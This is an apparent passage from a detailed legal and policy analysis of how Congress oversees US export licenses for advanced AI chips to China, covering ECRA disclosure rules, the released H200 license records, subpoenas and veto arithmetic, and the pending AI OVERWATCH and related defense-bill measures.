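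- Neither the committee nor any member may disclose what a company submitted in confidence, unless the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest."

The minority's right to request information is unusual. The law firm Covington's guide *When Congress Seeks Cos Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) explains that most agencies will probably comply with a committee's request but may give lower priority to one from an individual member. The Food and Drug Administration generally treats an individual member's request like one from the general public.

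Under ECRA, confidentiality does not justify withholding information from Congress. A dispute in 1975 shows why Congress wanted this rule, which it also included in the 1979 export statute. A House subcommittee had subpoenaed reports that American companies filed about the Arab boycott of Israel, and Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to provide them, citing the confidentiality clause in the export statute of the time. He handed them over after the subcommittee voted to recommend holding him in contempt.

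A member of Congress who read a license file aloud at a hearing would probably be protected from prosecution despite the ban on disclosure, although the member's chamber could impose discipline. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for legislative speech covered the reading.

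### Warren's demand in July 2026

On July 23, 2026, Warren, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked section 4820(h) in a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Her reasons, given in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), concern the January 2025 rule that makes chip factories presume certain chips are controlled.

That presumption helps only if a controlled chip needs a license for its destination. The worldwide license requirement lapsed in practice when Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that a factory could again make advanced chips for an unvetted middleman in a third country, which is how Huawei had obtained potentially millions of chips from TSMC. She wanted documents on the gap and said Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

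Warren clearly had the right to ask, since ECRA names the Banking Committee as overseeing the export regulations. It is less clear whether she could demand everything she wanted. The right covers information "obtained" under the export rules, which plainly includes what factories and exporters file. Kessler could argue that BIS did not "obtain" its own thinking about whether to enforce a rule. Warren could answer that nothing in section 4820(h) authorizes withholding information from Congress. But that only prevents BIS from citing ECRA's confidentiality rules as grounds for refusing, and BIS could still raise other objections, such as executive privilege.

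ECRA also sets no deadline for an answer, and a ranking member probably could not enforce the right in court. The nearest precedent concerns a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee require information from an agency. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that members could sue when an agency refused. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, but the members dropped their case in 2023 and the Court vacated the ruling.

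### The license records Mast released

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) presented the November 19 release of documents as the chairman's act. Under section 4820(h), a chairman can obtain confidential records alone but needs a committee vote to publish them. Inquisitr reported that committee members voted that day to make the documents public. Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat, could have obtained the same records, but he would have needed a majority to publish them.

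| License records for Nvidia and AMD chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested for Chinese companies, as of May 11, 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Approved, December 2025 through May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Approved for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Approved for Baidu | 43,000 |
| Approved for BYD | 4,000 |

Caixin's Chinese business news report *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) gives the total requested as 3.4 million chips, of which 879,000 were approved. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) cites the Washington Post's count of almost 580,000 for Nvidia, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

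All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approvals, but as of May 11 the records marked the shipments "approved, not shipped." Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that such companies received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, though the records do not show that they received that many.

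Later evidence suggests that far fewer chips were shipped than BIS approved. Kessler told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few." According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia reported in November that H200 and related sales in China brought in $2.4 billion in a quarter. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 H200s, roughly a sixth of the number approved. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them, but BIS licenses normally last four years, so unused approvals could still allow shipments.

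Commerce defended its H200 licensing, saying it follows the January 2026 rule and its extra security requirements. A BIS spokesperson added that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals and that several agencies take part in decisions. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complies with US export law.

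Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny." The committee said that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast said Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smugglers. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national-security sanctions. Mast's complaint was conditional ("If BIS approved the sale"), so it doesn't establish that BIS approved sales through either company.

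Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the opposite view, because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That ratio is weak evidence of careful review, because a buyer that expects rationing has a reason to request more than it needs, and chips not approved by May may have been awaiting a decision rather than refused. BIS's reasons for approving particular buyers would be better evidence, and a committee can demand at least those buyers' applications.

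### What outsiders can get

A journalist who asks BIS for Nvidia's licenses under the Freedom of Information Act will almost certainly get nothing, because section 4820(h) explicitly exempts licenses and license decisions from disclosure. Documents about the Entity List are less clearly exempt. In September 2023 the law firm Husch Blackwell requested the proposal and attachments behind the 2022 listing of its client, the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and that company's Japanese subsidiary.

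WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025), from a trade journal, describes what followed. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld them all. It later released ten pages in full and 124 in part, and then seven more, so after two rounds the firm had seen something of about a quarter of the file. BIS defended the rest on two grounds:

- The documents were classified. Judge John Bates found that BIS had only recited that release would gravely damage national security, without explaining how.
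- ECRA made them confidential. BIS applied the secrecy rule to anything "derived from or directly related to" information it had received. Bates held that this was too broad. In his reading, the rule protects information that someone submitted or BIS obtained in an activity like those on the statute's list.

Bates noted that Commerce had once asked Congress to exempt "all information" submitted under an earlier export statute, but that Congress had exempted only "export data." He also cited ECRA's policy that the export control system be transparent.

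In that October 2025 ruling, Bates denied both sides' requests for judgment and declined to read the documents privately at that stage, 25 months after the firm had asked for them. Still, his interpretation could help a listed company get some of the government's reasoning, which it cannot obtain through an ordinary lawsuit under ECRA. It would be less useful to someone who wants to know why BIS approved a sale, because even if an internal memo fell outside ECRA's secrecy rule, BIS could invoke the separate exemption for internal deliberations, which generally lasts 25 years.

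### Audits

Auditors can see more than people who request records. GAO can examine confidential license files and sue an agency for records, with exceptions that include certain foreign intelligence activities. It may share confidential licensing information with Congress but may not publish it. Commerce's inspector general also has broad access to the department's records.

In 2002 GAO found that US agencies decided export licenses one by one but had not assessed the combined effect of China's purchases of chipmaking technology on American security. In December 2024 it reported on how Commerce had carried out its 2022 and 2023 chip rules and on the difficulties companies had in complying. Congress also required the inspectors general of several departments to review controls on militarily useful technology every year from 2000 to 2007.

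An audit would suit the factual conditions on H200 licenses. An auditor could compare Nvidia's shipments to China with its American sales, confirm that a laboratory tested each shipment, and check whether any American order was late. Auditors are less likely to settle whether approving Tencent was wise. Audits also tend to take many months, and an agency can reject their recommendations. The President can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

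### Advance notice of new rules

Audits and document requests usually come after a decision. Section 4821(c) is meant to warn Congress earlier by requiring the President to notify one committee in each chamber before changing the export regulations.

The text sets no minimum notice period, so a notice the evening before publication might satisfy it. The committees have no power to delay the rule. The duty covers only amendments, and most of the decisions that opened sales to China were not amendments.

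| Decision | Must the President notify the committees first? | Can a committee demand the records? | Is there a fast procedure for canceling it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the regulations, such as the January 2026 review policy | Yes | Yes, at least what BIS received | Yes, under the Congressional Review Act |
| Public promise not to enforce a rule | Probably not, because the text stays the same | In part | Yes, on GAO's reasoning |
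| Private letter requiring a license | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Export license | No | Yes | No |

The committees would therefore have received notice that BIS was moving H200s to case-by-case review, but they had no right to be notified of each approval that followed and had to know enough to ask.

### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress can get information by questioning officials in public, but what it learns depends on what it asks. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, Bloomberg Government reported. His answer covered sales up to then and did not indicate how many chips BIS would clear by May.

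Company executives have been more forthcoming. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had voluntarily agreed to interviews with three House committees. Their testimony gave the public its fullest account of how the President negotiated over a share of chip sales.

Getting Lutnick to testify took longer. He was due at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 but withdrew. *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (Bragg, 2026) described the withdrawal as a possible strain on his relations with Republicans. After offering a closed interview, he agreed on December 2 to appear in public. *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (CBS News, 2026) gives the date of that appearance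 as December 17.

On December 3 the committee nevertheless authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear, on a motion by Thom Tillis, a Republican. *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the motion passed by voice vote with no audible objection and lets the chairman, Tim Scott, issue the subpoena without another vote.

Congress can subpoena a cabinet secretary more easily than it can enforce the subpoena. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas, but the statute that allows this excludes officials who refuse on grounds the executive branch has authorized. The Senate can also refer a refusal for criminal prosecution, but whether to prosecute would be up to the Justice Department. In July 2019 the House voted 230 to 198 to hold Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Attorney General William Barr in contempt over census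 documents, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute either of them.

The pressure is mainly political, and it is strongest when it comes from the President's own party. Tillis's motion and Mast's release both came from Republicans under a Republican President, but neither could revoke a license.

### Why canceling a decision takes a law

Congress could once block executive decisions more simply, through the *legislative vetoes* it wrote into many statutes from the 1930s. These let one or both chambers cancel a decision without the President's signature. The 1979 export statute, for example, let the two chambers jointly reject some limits on agricultural exports.

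The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The House then vetoed that decision. The Court ruled for Chadha, seven to two. The majority reasoned that changing the legal rights of a person outside Congress is a legislative act, which under the Constitution must pass both chambers and go to the President. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a ruling against a veto that required both chambers, because that procedure also left out the President.

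Justice White warned in dissent that the ruling would force Congress either to refuse to delegate power or to delegate it and lose control over how officials used it. ECRA is an example of the second. Congress delegated the power to license chip exports and can now reverse a particular decision only by passing another law.

At full attendance, a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House and 51 to pass the Senate, where opponents can usually require 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. A veto therefore stands if 146 representatives or 34 senators vote to sustain it.

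If the President's party held 218 House seats and 53 Senate seats, 73 of its representatives and 20 of its senators would have to join every opposition member to cancel a set of H200 licenses over a veto. Congress would also have to act quickly, because the law could not bring back chips that had already shipped.

### How often Congress has ended an emergency

Votes on national emergencies are a good test of this arithmetic, because Congress gave itself a fast procedure for them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two chambers end an emergency without the President. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

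| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, February and March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the House failed to override, 248–181 |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override, 53–36 |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Drug trafficking from Canada, the basis for tariffs, 2025 and 2026 | 219–211 | 51–48, and later 50–46 | The chambers passed separate resolutions |

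In 2019, the House fell 38 votes short of the 286 it needed to override a veto. That October, the Senate fell seven short of the 60 it needed, though 11 senators did not vote, and the House would have had to override as well. Biden signed the COVID-19 resolution about a month before he had planned to end that emergency himself.

A majority can also block the fast procedure. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count toward the deadline for a vote on the Canada emergency. The House did not vote until February 2026, nine days before the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA did not authorize the tariffs.

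Congress would face more procedural obstacles in canceling a chip license, because ECRA has no comparable fast procedure. Ending an emergency would not help, since BIS's licensing power under ECRA doesn't depend on one. Some members might be more willing to oppose a President over military technology than over a border wall, and both parties have supported chip controls, but overriding a veto would still require two-thirds of each chamber.

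### Spending limits

Congress has more leverage when it puts a restriction in a bill the President needs. A spending law can forbid Commerce to use any of its money for a particular purpose, and a President who objects must accept the limit or veto the department's funding along with it. For years, Congress used Commerce's annual spending law to bar officials from using funds to require export licenses for some low-value firearm parts going to Canada.

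A spending limit could work well against license approvals. If Congress barred BIS from spending money to approve H200 licenses for China, staff could not lawfully process the applications, and the license requirement would keep the chips from leaving. The limit would work badly against non-enforcement, because ignoring a violation requires no spending. Limits in annual spending laws also usually expire with the fiscal year, so opponents of a sale would have to get the limit renewed every year.

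Presidents sometimes treat such limits as unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The science office took part in talks with Chinese officials anyway, relying on the Justice Department's view that the ban could not restrict diplomacy. GAO concluded that the office had broken the law, but GAO had no power to punish anyone. Congress cut the office's next budget by about a third.

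## What would the bills now before Congress change?

Congress can put permanent law, as well as spending limits, into a bill the President needs. Supporters of tighter chip controls have chosen the annual defense authorization bill for this purpose, which sets military policy and authorizes the Pentagon's budget. As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders planned to attach three chip bills to the fiscal 2027 version, but none of the three was law.

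### The state of the defense bill

The House passed its version of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to *FY2027 NDAA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On July 14, a motion to take up the Senate's version had won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed to end debate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported on July 15 that the Senate's package of agreed changes would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three.

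Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed and cited a Bloomberg report that they might release the combined text that week. Both chambers would then have to pass it.

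Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years since 1977 in which a defense bill became law despite a veto. Congress usually passed a revised bill, but in January 2021 it overrode President Trump's veto. A President risks far more politically by vetoing a whole defense bill than by vetoing a resolution against a single license.

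### Which chips and buyers AI OVERWATCH covers

Lawmakers have published three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with Elizabeth Warren among the cosponsors. In June, Mast offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

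All three versions cover data center chips and products that contain them. A chip is covered if it belongs in the main AI chip entries of the Commerce Control List, if it is functionally equivalent to one that does, or if it meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 with a *performance density* of at least 1.6 (performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters);
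- a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, links to other chips of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

The bill's bandwidth test would cover the H20, whose memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second. The bill would therefore put into public law a control that BIS imposed by private letter.

The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The 2026 versions would let the Secretary of State add others under a US arms embargo. The requirement depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so sales to a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary would need a license. BIS's rules already work this way, but a statute would be harder to change.

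| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest chips | No separate ban | Commerce must deny every license | Commerce must deny every license |
| Notice to Congress before other licenses | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Resolution to block a license | Yes, with a fast procedure in the Senate | Not mentioned | Yes, without a fast procedure |
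| When Commerce may start changing the chip thresholds | 18 months after it submits a required strategy | 24 months after | 24 months after |
| Waiver | None | None | None |

### The ban on the strongest chips

The two 2026 versions create a second category, "restricted" chips, for which Commerce "shall deny all licenses." A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same threshold that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, is below the threshold, while its newer Blackwell processors are well above it.

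A chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 faces a much lower limit, starting at a TPP of 4,800, roughly that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Nvidia could therefore sell its old H200 to China with a license, but not a new, weaker chip designed for the Chinese market that exceeded the lower limits. The rule would make it harder to repeat what Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, though a new chip that stayed just under the lower limits, as the H20 did, would avoid the ban.

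Faisal reports that the negotiated bill would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. None of the published versions contains a ban of that length. The 2026 versions set no end date, but they let Commerce revise the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after it submits an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. Commerce would first need a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee, and would have to consult the two committees and update the strategy. The likeliest explanation is that negotiators cut the 24 months to 18, the period in Mast's original bill. If so, the ban would not end automatically, and Commerce could loosen it only after that period.

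The ban's end date depends on when the executive writes and submits a strategy, and the published versions set no deadline for it. If Commerce submitted the strategy at the end of January 2027, an 18-month period would end in July 2028. If it did so a year later, the ban would last a year longer.

Two other provisions would affect H200s immediately. One would terminate every existing license for a covered chip going to one of these countries or its companies, which would cancel any unused part of the approvals that Mast made public in November. The other would require Commerce to refuse any new application within one business day, until 14 days after it submitted the strategy.

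### What Commerce would have to send to Congress

After that freeze, Commerce could again license H200-class chips, but only after sending the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application and proposed license. The notice would have to give the quantity, the chip's technical parameters, the buyer and every license condition. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale:

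- has enforceable safeguards against any support for the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern;
- will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of these chips to American buyers;
- will not reduce the American lead in total installed computing power over the buyer's country;
- will not harm national security.

Commerce would have to attach its analysis for each point, along with an assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could add a competing assessment, which would let the committees see a disagreement that now stays in license files within the executive branch.

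The 2026 versions also require Commerce to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, those capabilities. Commerce would struggle to certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The sponsors loosened the supply requirement, however. Mast's first bill required Commerce to certify that there was enough of every major component, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. Few sales could have met that test during a memory shortage, and in the later versions the test is only whether a license would do harm.

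Congress would see the notices, but the public might not. Under the June version, a resolution against a sale may disclose only the buyer, the quantity and the chip's specifications. A member could apparently publish those facts by introducing a resolution, whereas today a chairman needs a committee vote to release them. If no member introduced a resolution, the public might never hear of the sale.

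### How Congress reviews arms sales

The 30-day window copies the procedure for major weapons sales. Congress began requiring advance notice of them in 1974, and the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 set the main terms. The executive must notify Congress of sales above certain dollar values and then wait 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close partners. During that time Congress may pass a joint resolution of disapproval. A fast procedure in the Senate prevents a committee from holding the resolution indefinitely and a minority from filibustering it. Congress could originally block a sale without the President, but after *Chadha* it changed the law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

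No joint resolution has ever stopped an arms sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted by large margins against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution after dropping the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate vote to override was 66 to 34, one vote short of the two-thirds needed.

The next serious confrontation began in May 2019, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over Iran and approved 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion, without the waiting period. The Act allows this when the President states that an emergency requires the sale. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales, two of them by 53 votes to 45. The House passed three of the resolutions in July, by about 238 to 190, and President Trump vetoed them. On July 29 the Senate failed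 to override any of the vetoes. The most votes any override received was 46, with 41 against, and it needed 58.

The emergency declaration also bypassed an informal check that had worked better than the formal one. By custom, the State Department shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before it sends formal notice, and it usually waits if one of them objects. Senator Bob Menendez had used this custom to hold up sales of precision-guided bombs to the two Gulf monarchies for about a year. Because no law requires the State Department to respect such a hold, the administration could override it.

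Dollar thresholds were another weakness. In 2020 the State Department's inspector general reported that the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since January 2017 that were each too small to require notice. Together they were worth about $11.2 billion.

The published versions of AI OVERWATCH avoid two of these problems. They have no emergency waiver, and they set no minimum size, so a company could not escape review by splitting an order. But none includes an equivalent of the informal hold, which has given members most of their influence over arms sales.

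### A license for 50,000 chips, day by day

Suppose the freeze has ended, the departments have agreed, and Commerce wants to license 50,000 H200s for the Shenzhen cloud company, a sale worth $1.25 billion at $25,000 a chip. Suppose also that the final law includes the Senate's fast procedure, as Mast's first bill did, and that opponents have a majority in both chambers and move quickly.

- Day 0, a Monday: The two committees receive the application, the proposed license and the certifications.
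- Day 3: After staff have read the file, a senator introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. It goes to the Banking Committee.
- Day 14: The committee has not acted within ten days, so the senator moves to take the resolution away from it. A simple majority agrees.
- Day 16: The Senate passes the resolution, 54 to 45, after a debate limited to ten hours.
- Day 17: The House refers it to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill gives the House no way to take the resolution from the committee, so the chairman could end the effort here. In this case he supports it.
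- Day 22: The committee reports the resolution.
- Day 24: The House passes it, 225 to 205.
- Day 25: Congress presents it to the President, who has ten days to act, not counting Sundays.
- Day 30: The window closes, and Commerce issues the license. The resolution is still on the President's desk.
- Day 37: The President vetoes it.
- Day 39: The Senate votes 55 to 44 to override, 11 votes short.

A President who supported the sale could wait until after the license was issued to veto the resolution. In Mast's versions, a resolution blocks a license only if Congress *enacts* it before Day 30. To force the President to decide by then, both chambers would have to pass it by Day 17, the day after the Senate voted in this example. If Congress overrode a veto after Day 30, the resolution would still become law and could stop chips that had not yet shipped, but not those already in Shenzhen.

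Under the June version, the resolution would probably never get that far. Without a fast procedure, 41 senators could block it, and House leaders could decline to schedule a vote. Between July 10 and September 7, the summer provision would require Commerce to give 60 days' notice, but Congress would still have only 30 days to enact a resolution.

The practical benefit of the window is therefore that the committees would learn the buyer's name while they could still question officials, hold up other legislation or publicize the sale. In the arms trade, such pressure has sometimes led administrations to change or delay sales that Congress could not formally stop.

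The ban would be much easier to enforce than the window. It would be the type of clear prohibition that Changji Esquel could not find in ECRA, so a court could use ultra vires review to strike down a Blackwell license or a license issued on Day 20. But someone with standing would have to sue, and the bill does not provide for that. A court could not judge the certifications themselves, because the new section would join the part of ECRA that is exempt from the APA.

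### The other four bills

Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga's amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a study, in consultation with the public, of which mechanisms could verify this reliably. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, so the industry may already be able to do some of what the bill would require.

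The MATCH Act targets chipmaking tools from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, replacing some of the negotiation that countries have conducted with Washington since 2022. Negotiators softened an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China, so ASML would instead need US permission to service them. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

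The Remote Access Security Act would add foreign companies' remote use of controlled chips to the activities that BIS may regulate. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. BIS's November rule on remote computing relies on controlling chip sales, and the bill would give BIS firmer authority over chip rental. Faisal reports that the negotiated AI OVERWATCH text includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

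The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to a supporter's summary quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, companies could not have exported the chips to adversaries while American customers had unmet orders. The Senate included the measure in the defense bill for fiscal 2026, which it passed 77 to 20. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. BIS's January 2026 rule still requires sellers to certify that no American order will be delayed, and AI OVERWATCH would require Commerce to make a similar determination for each sale.

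| Bill | Does it set policy or constrain how officials decide? | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH | Both: it bans the strongest chips and requires notice and certifications for the rest | Due to join the defense bill |
| Chip Security | Sets policy, but leaves the method to Commerce | Due to join the defense bill |
| MATCH | Sets policy and a deadline for allies | Due to join the defense bill |
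| Remote Access Security | Neither: it gives BIS more power | Passed the House separately; related language reportedly in AI OVERWATCH |
| GAIN AI | Constrains decisions by putting American orders first | Dropped from the defense bill in 2025 |

### For and against

FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, describes the House bill in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) as a way for Congress to oversee sales of sensitive chips to adversaries. Its April endorsement of the Senate version (FDD Action, 2026) presents the Blackwell ban as writing President Trump's own policy into law and argues that American firms should not wait behind customers in hostile countries. The argument for writing the policy into law is more persuasive than it may look, because a President who can change the policy can also allow sales in return for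 money. Huang has told House investigators that Nvidia would pay a 25% fee on Blackwell sales, and a statutory ban would prevent the President from allowing those sales in return for the fee.

The bills have support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH in January by 42 votes to 2, and Warren supports all three measures due to be added to the defense bill. In her opening statement on December 3, she asked how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

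The White House has resisted such limits. It backed the removal of GAIN AI in 2025, and in January 2026 David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post that called AI OVERWATCH an attempt to strip the President of authority. There is a serious argument for that complaint, since a President negotiating with Beijing may need to offer chips in return for rare earths, and a 30-day delay followed by a public fight would make the offer less credible. The administration could also say that it has tightened some controls itself, including those on remote access.

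Nvidia's position is less clear. Faisal reports that, at the hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill and then claiming to support it, and that Huang did not recall the comment. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s, so it may have less to lose than it did a year ago.

Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urges lawmakers in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Beijing objects that the measures threaten supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

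The industry mainly argues that controls push China to build its own chips. AI OVERWATCH would require Commerce to study that question, including whether China would slow its own chip programs if it could buy American chips. But the bill would cancel existing licenses before the study began, and its ban on Blackwell-class chips would continue whatever the study found.

Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. A TPP of 21,000 is the upper limit of what BIS will consider for China today, but chips improve quickly, and by 2028 the ban may cover processors that Chinese companies can make themselves. Letting officials raise the threshold after 18 or 24 months reduces that risk, but it gives the executive back some of the discretion that the ban removes.

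### Companies that BIS refuses

Almost every provision in these bills guards against permissive decisions. Under AI OVERWATCH, Congress could block a license, but neither Congress nor a court could order Commerce to grant one. During the bill's initial freeze, officials would have to refuse applications without considering them. Companies whose licenses the bill terminated would get no hearing.

The bill also covers any buyer located in a country of concern, even if the company isn't Chinese. An American retailer that wanted 200 H200s for its own data center in Shanghai would face the same freeze and 30-day notice as Alibaba. If Commerce then refused the sale for a bad reason, the retailer's supplier would have the same internal appeal and slim chance in court as it has now.

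American cloud companies would get one concession. Commerce would have to set up a program letting a "trusted United States person" send covered chips to its own data centers abroad without a license, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, submit to annual audits or attestations, and be no more than 10% owned by entities based in countries of concern. It could then equip a data center in the Gulf without the license that BIS now requires. Commerce would decide who qualified, and the bill provides no appeal for companies it turns down.

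## Which procedures would suit high-stakes decisions about AI compute?

The chip bills before Congress would add notices and bans but leave most of the licensing procedure unchanged. Judges, legal scholars, senators and one AI company have proposed deeper changes to how the government makes security decisions. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and AI chips differ from the usual subject of a government license in ways that affect which ideas would work.

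### Why chips are a hard case

Commerce can refund a wrongful fine, but it cannot recall chips it should not have licensed. The location checks in the Chip Security Act might show officials where those chips are, but would not bring them back.

Delay is also more harmful than usual because Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips roughly every year. A lawsuit as long as DJI's, which has run for 22 months so far, would outlast the product in dispute. Some of the evidence about a buyer comes from intelligence that the government cannot publish. The sellers also hold much of the technical knowledge, and BIS relies on Nvidia and AMD to describe the chip, the customer and the supply.

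*Compute governance* means regulating AI through the chips it needs. An early paper on the subject, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), argues that chips are a good point of control because governments can detect large data centers, deny chips to particular users and count computing power, and because very few companies make the hardware. It also warns that such controls could concentrate power, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, revisiting the thresholds at which controls apply and adding procedural safeguards.

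Newer work suggests that the stakes have risen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the total. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize power because they would no longer need the cooperation of many others. One of the three dangers it identifies is exclusive access to the most capable systems.

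Unlike a coup, favoritism is not a speculative risk. An office that can refuse compute to one company and grant it to a rival influences who builds the strongest AI, even if each decision looks defensible alone. A good procedure therefore has to let reviewers compare decisions as well as check each one.

### Repealing or narrowing the exemption

The simplest reform would let exporters sue under the APA. Cordell argued for this in the 1991 National Academies paper, and Congress could model it on the 1990 House bill, which kept the exemption from the APA only for choices about what to control. That text would shield BIS's choice to control chips like the H200 from APA review, but it would let a judge review a refusal to license them, and probably also the January 2026 switch from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

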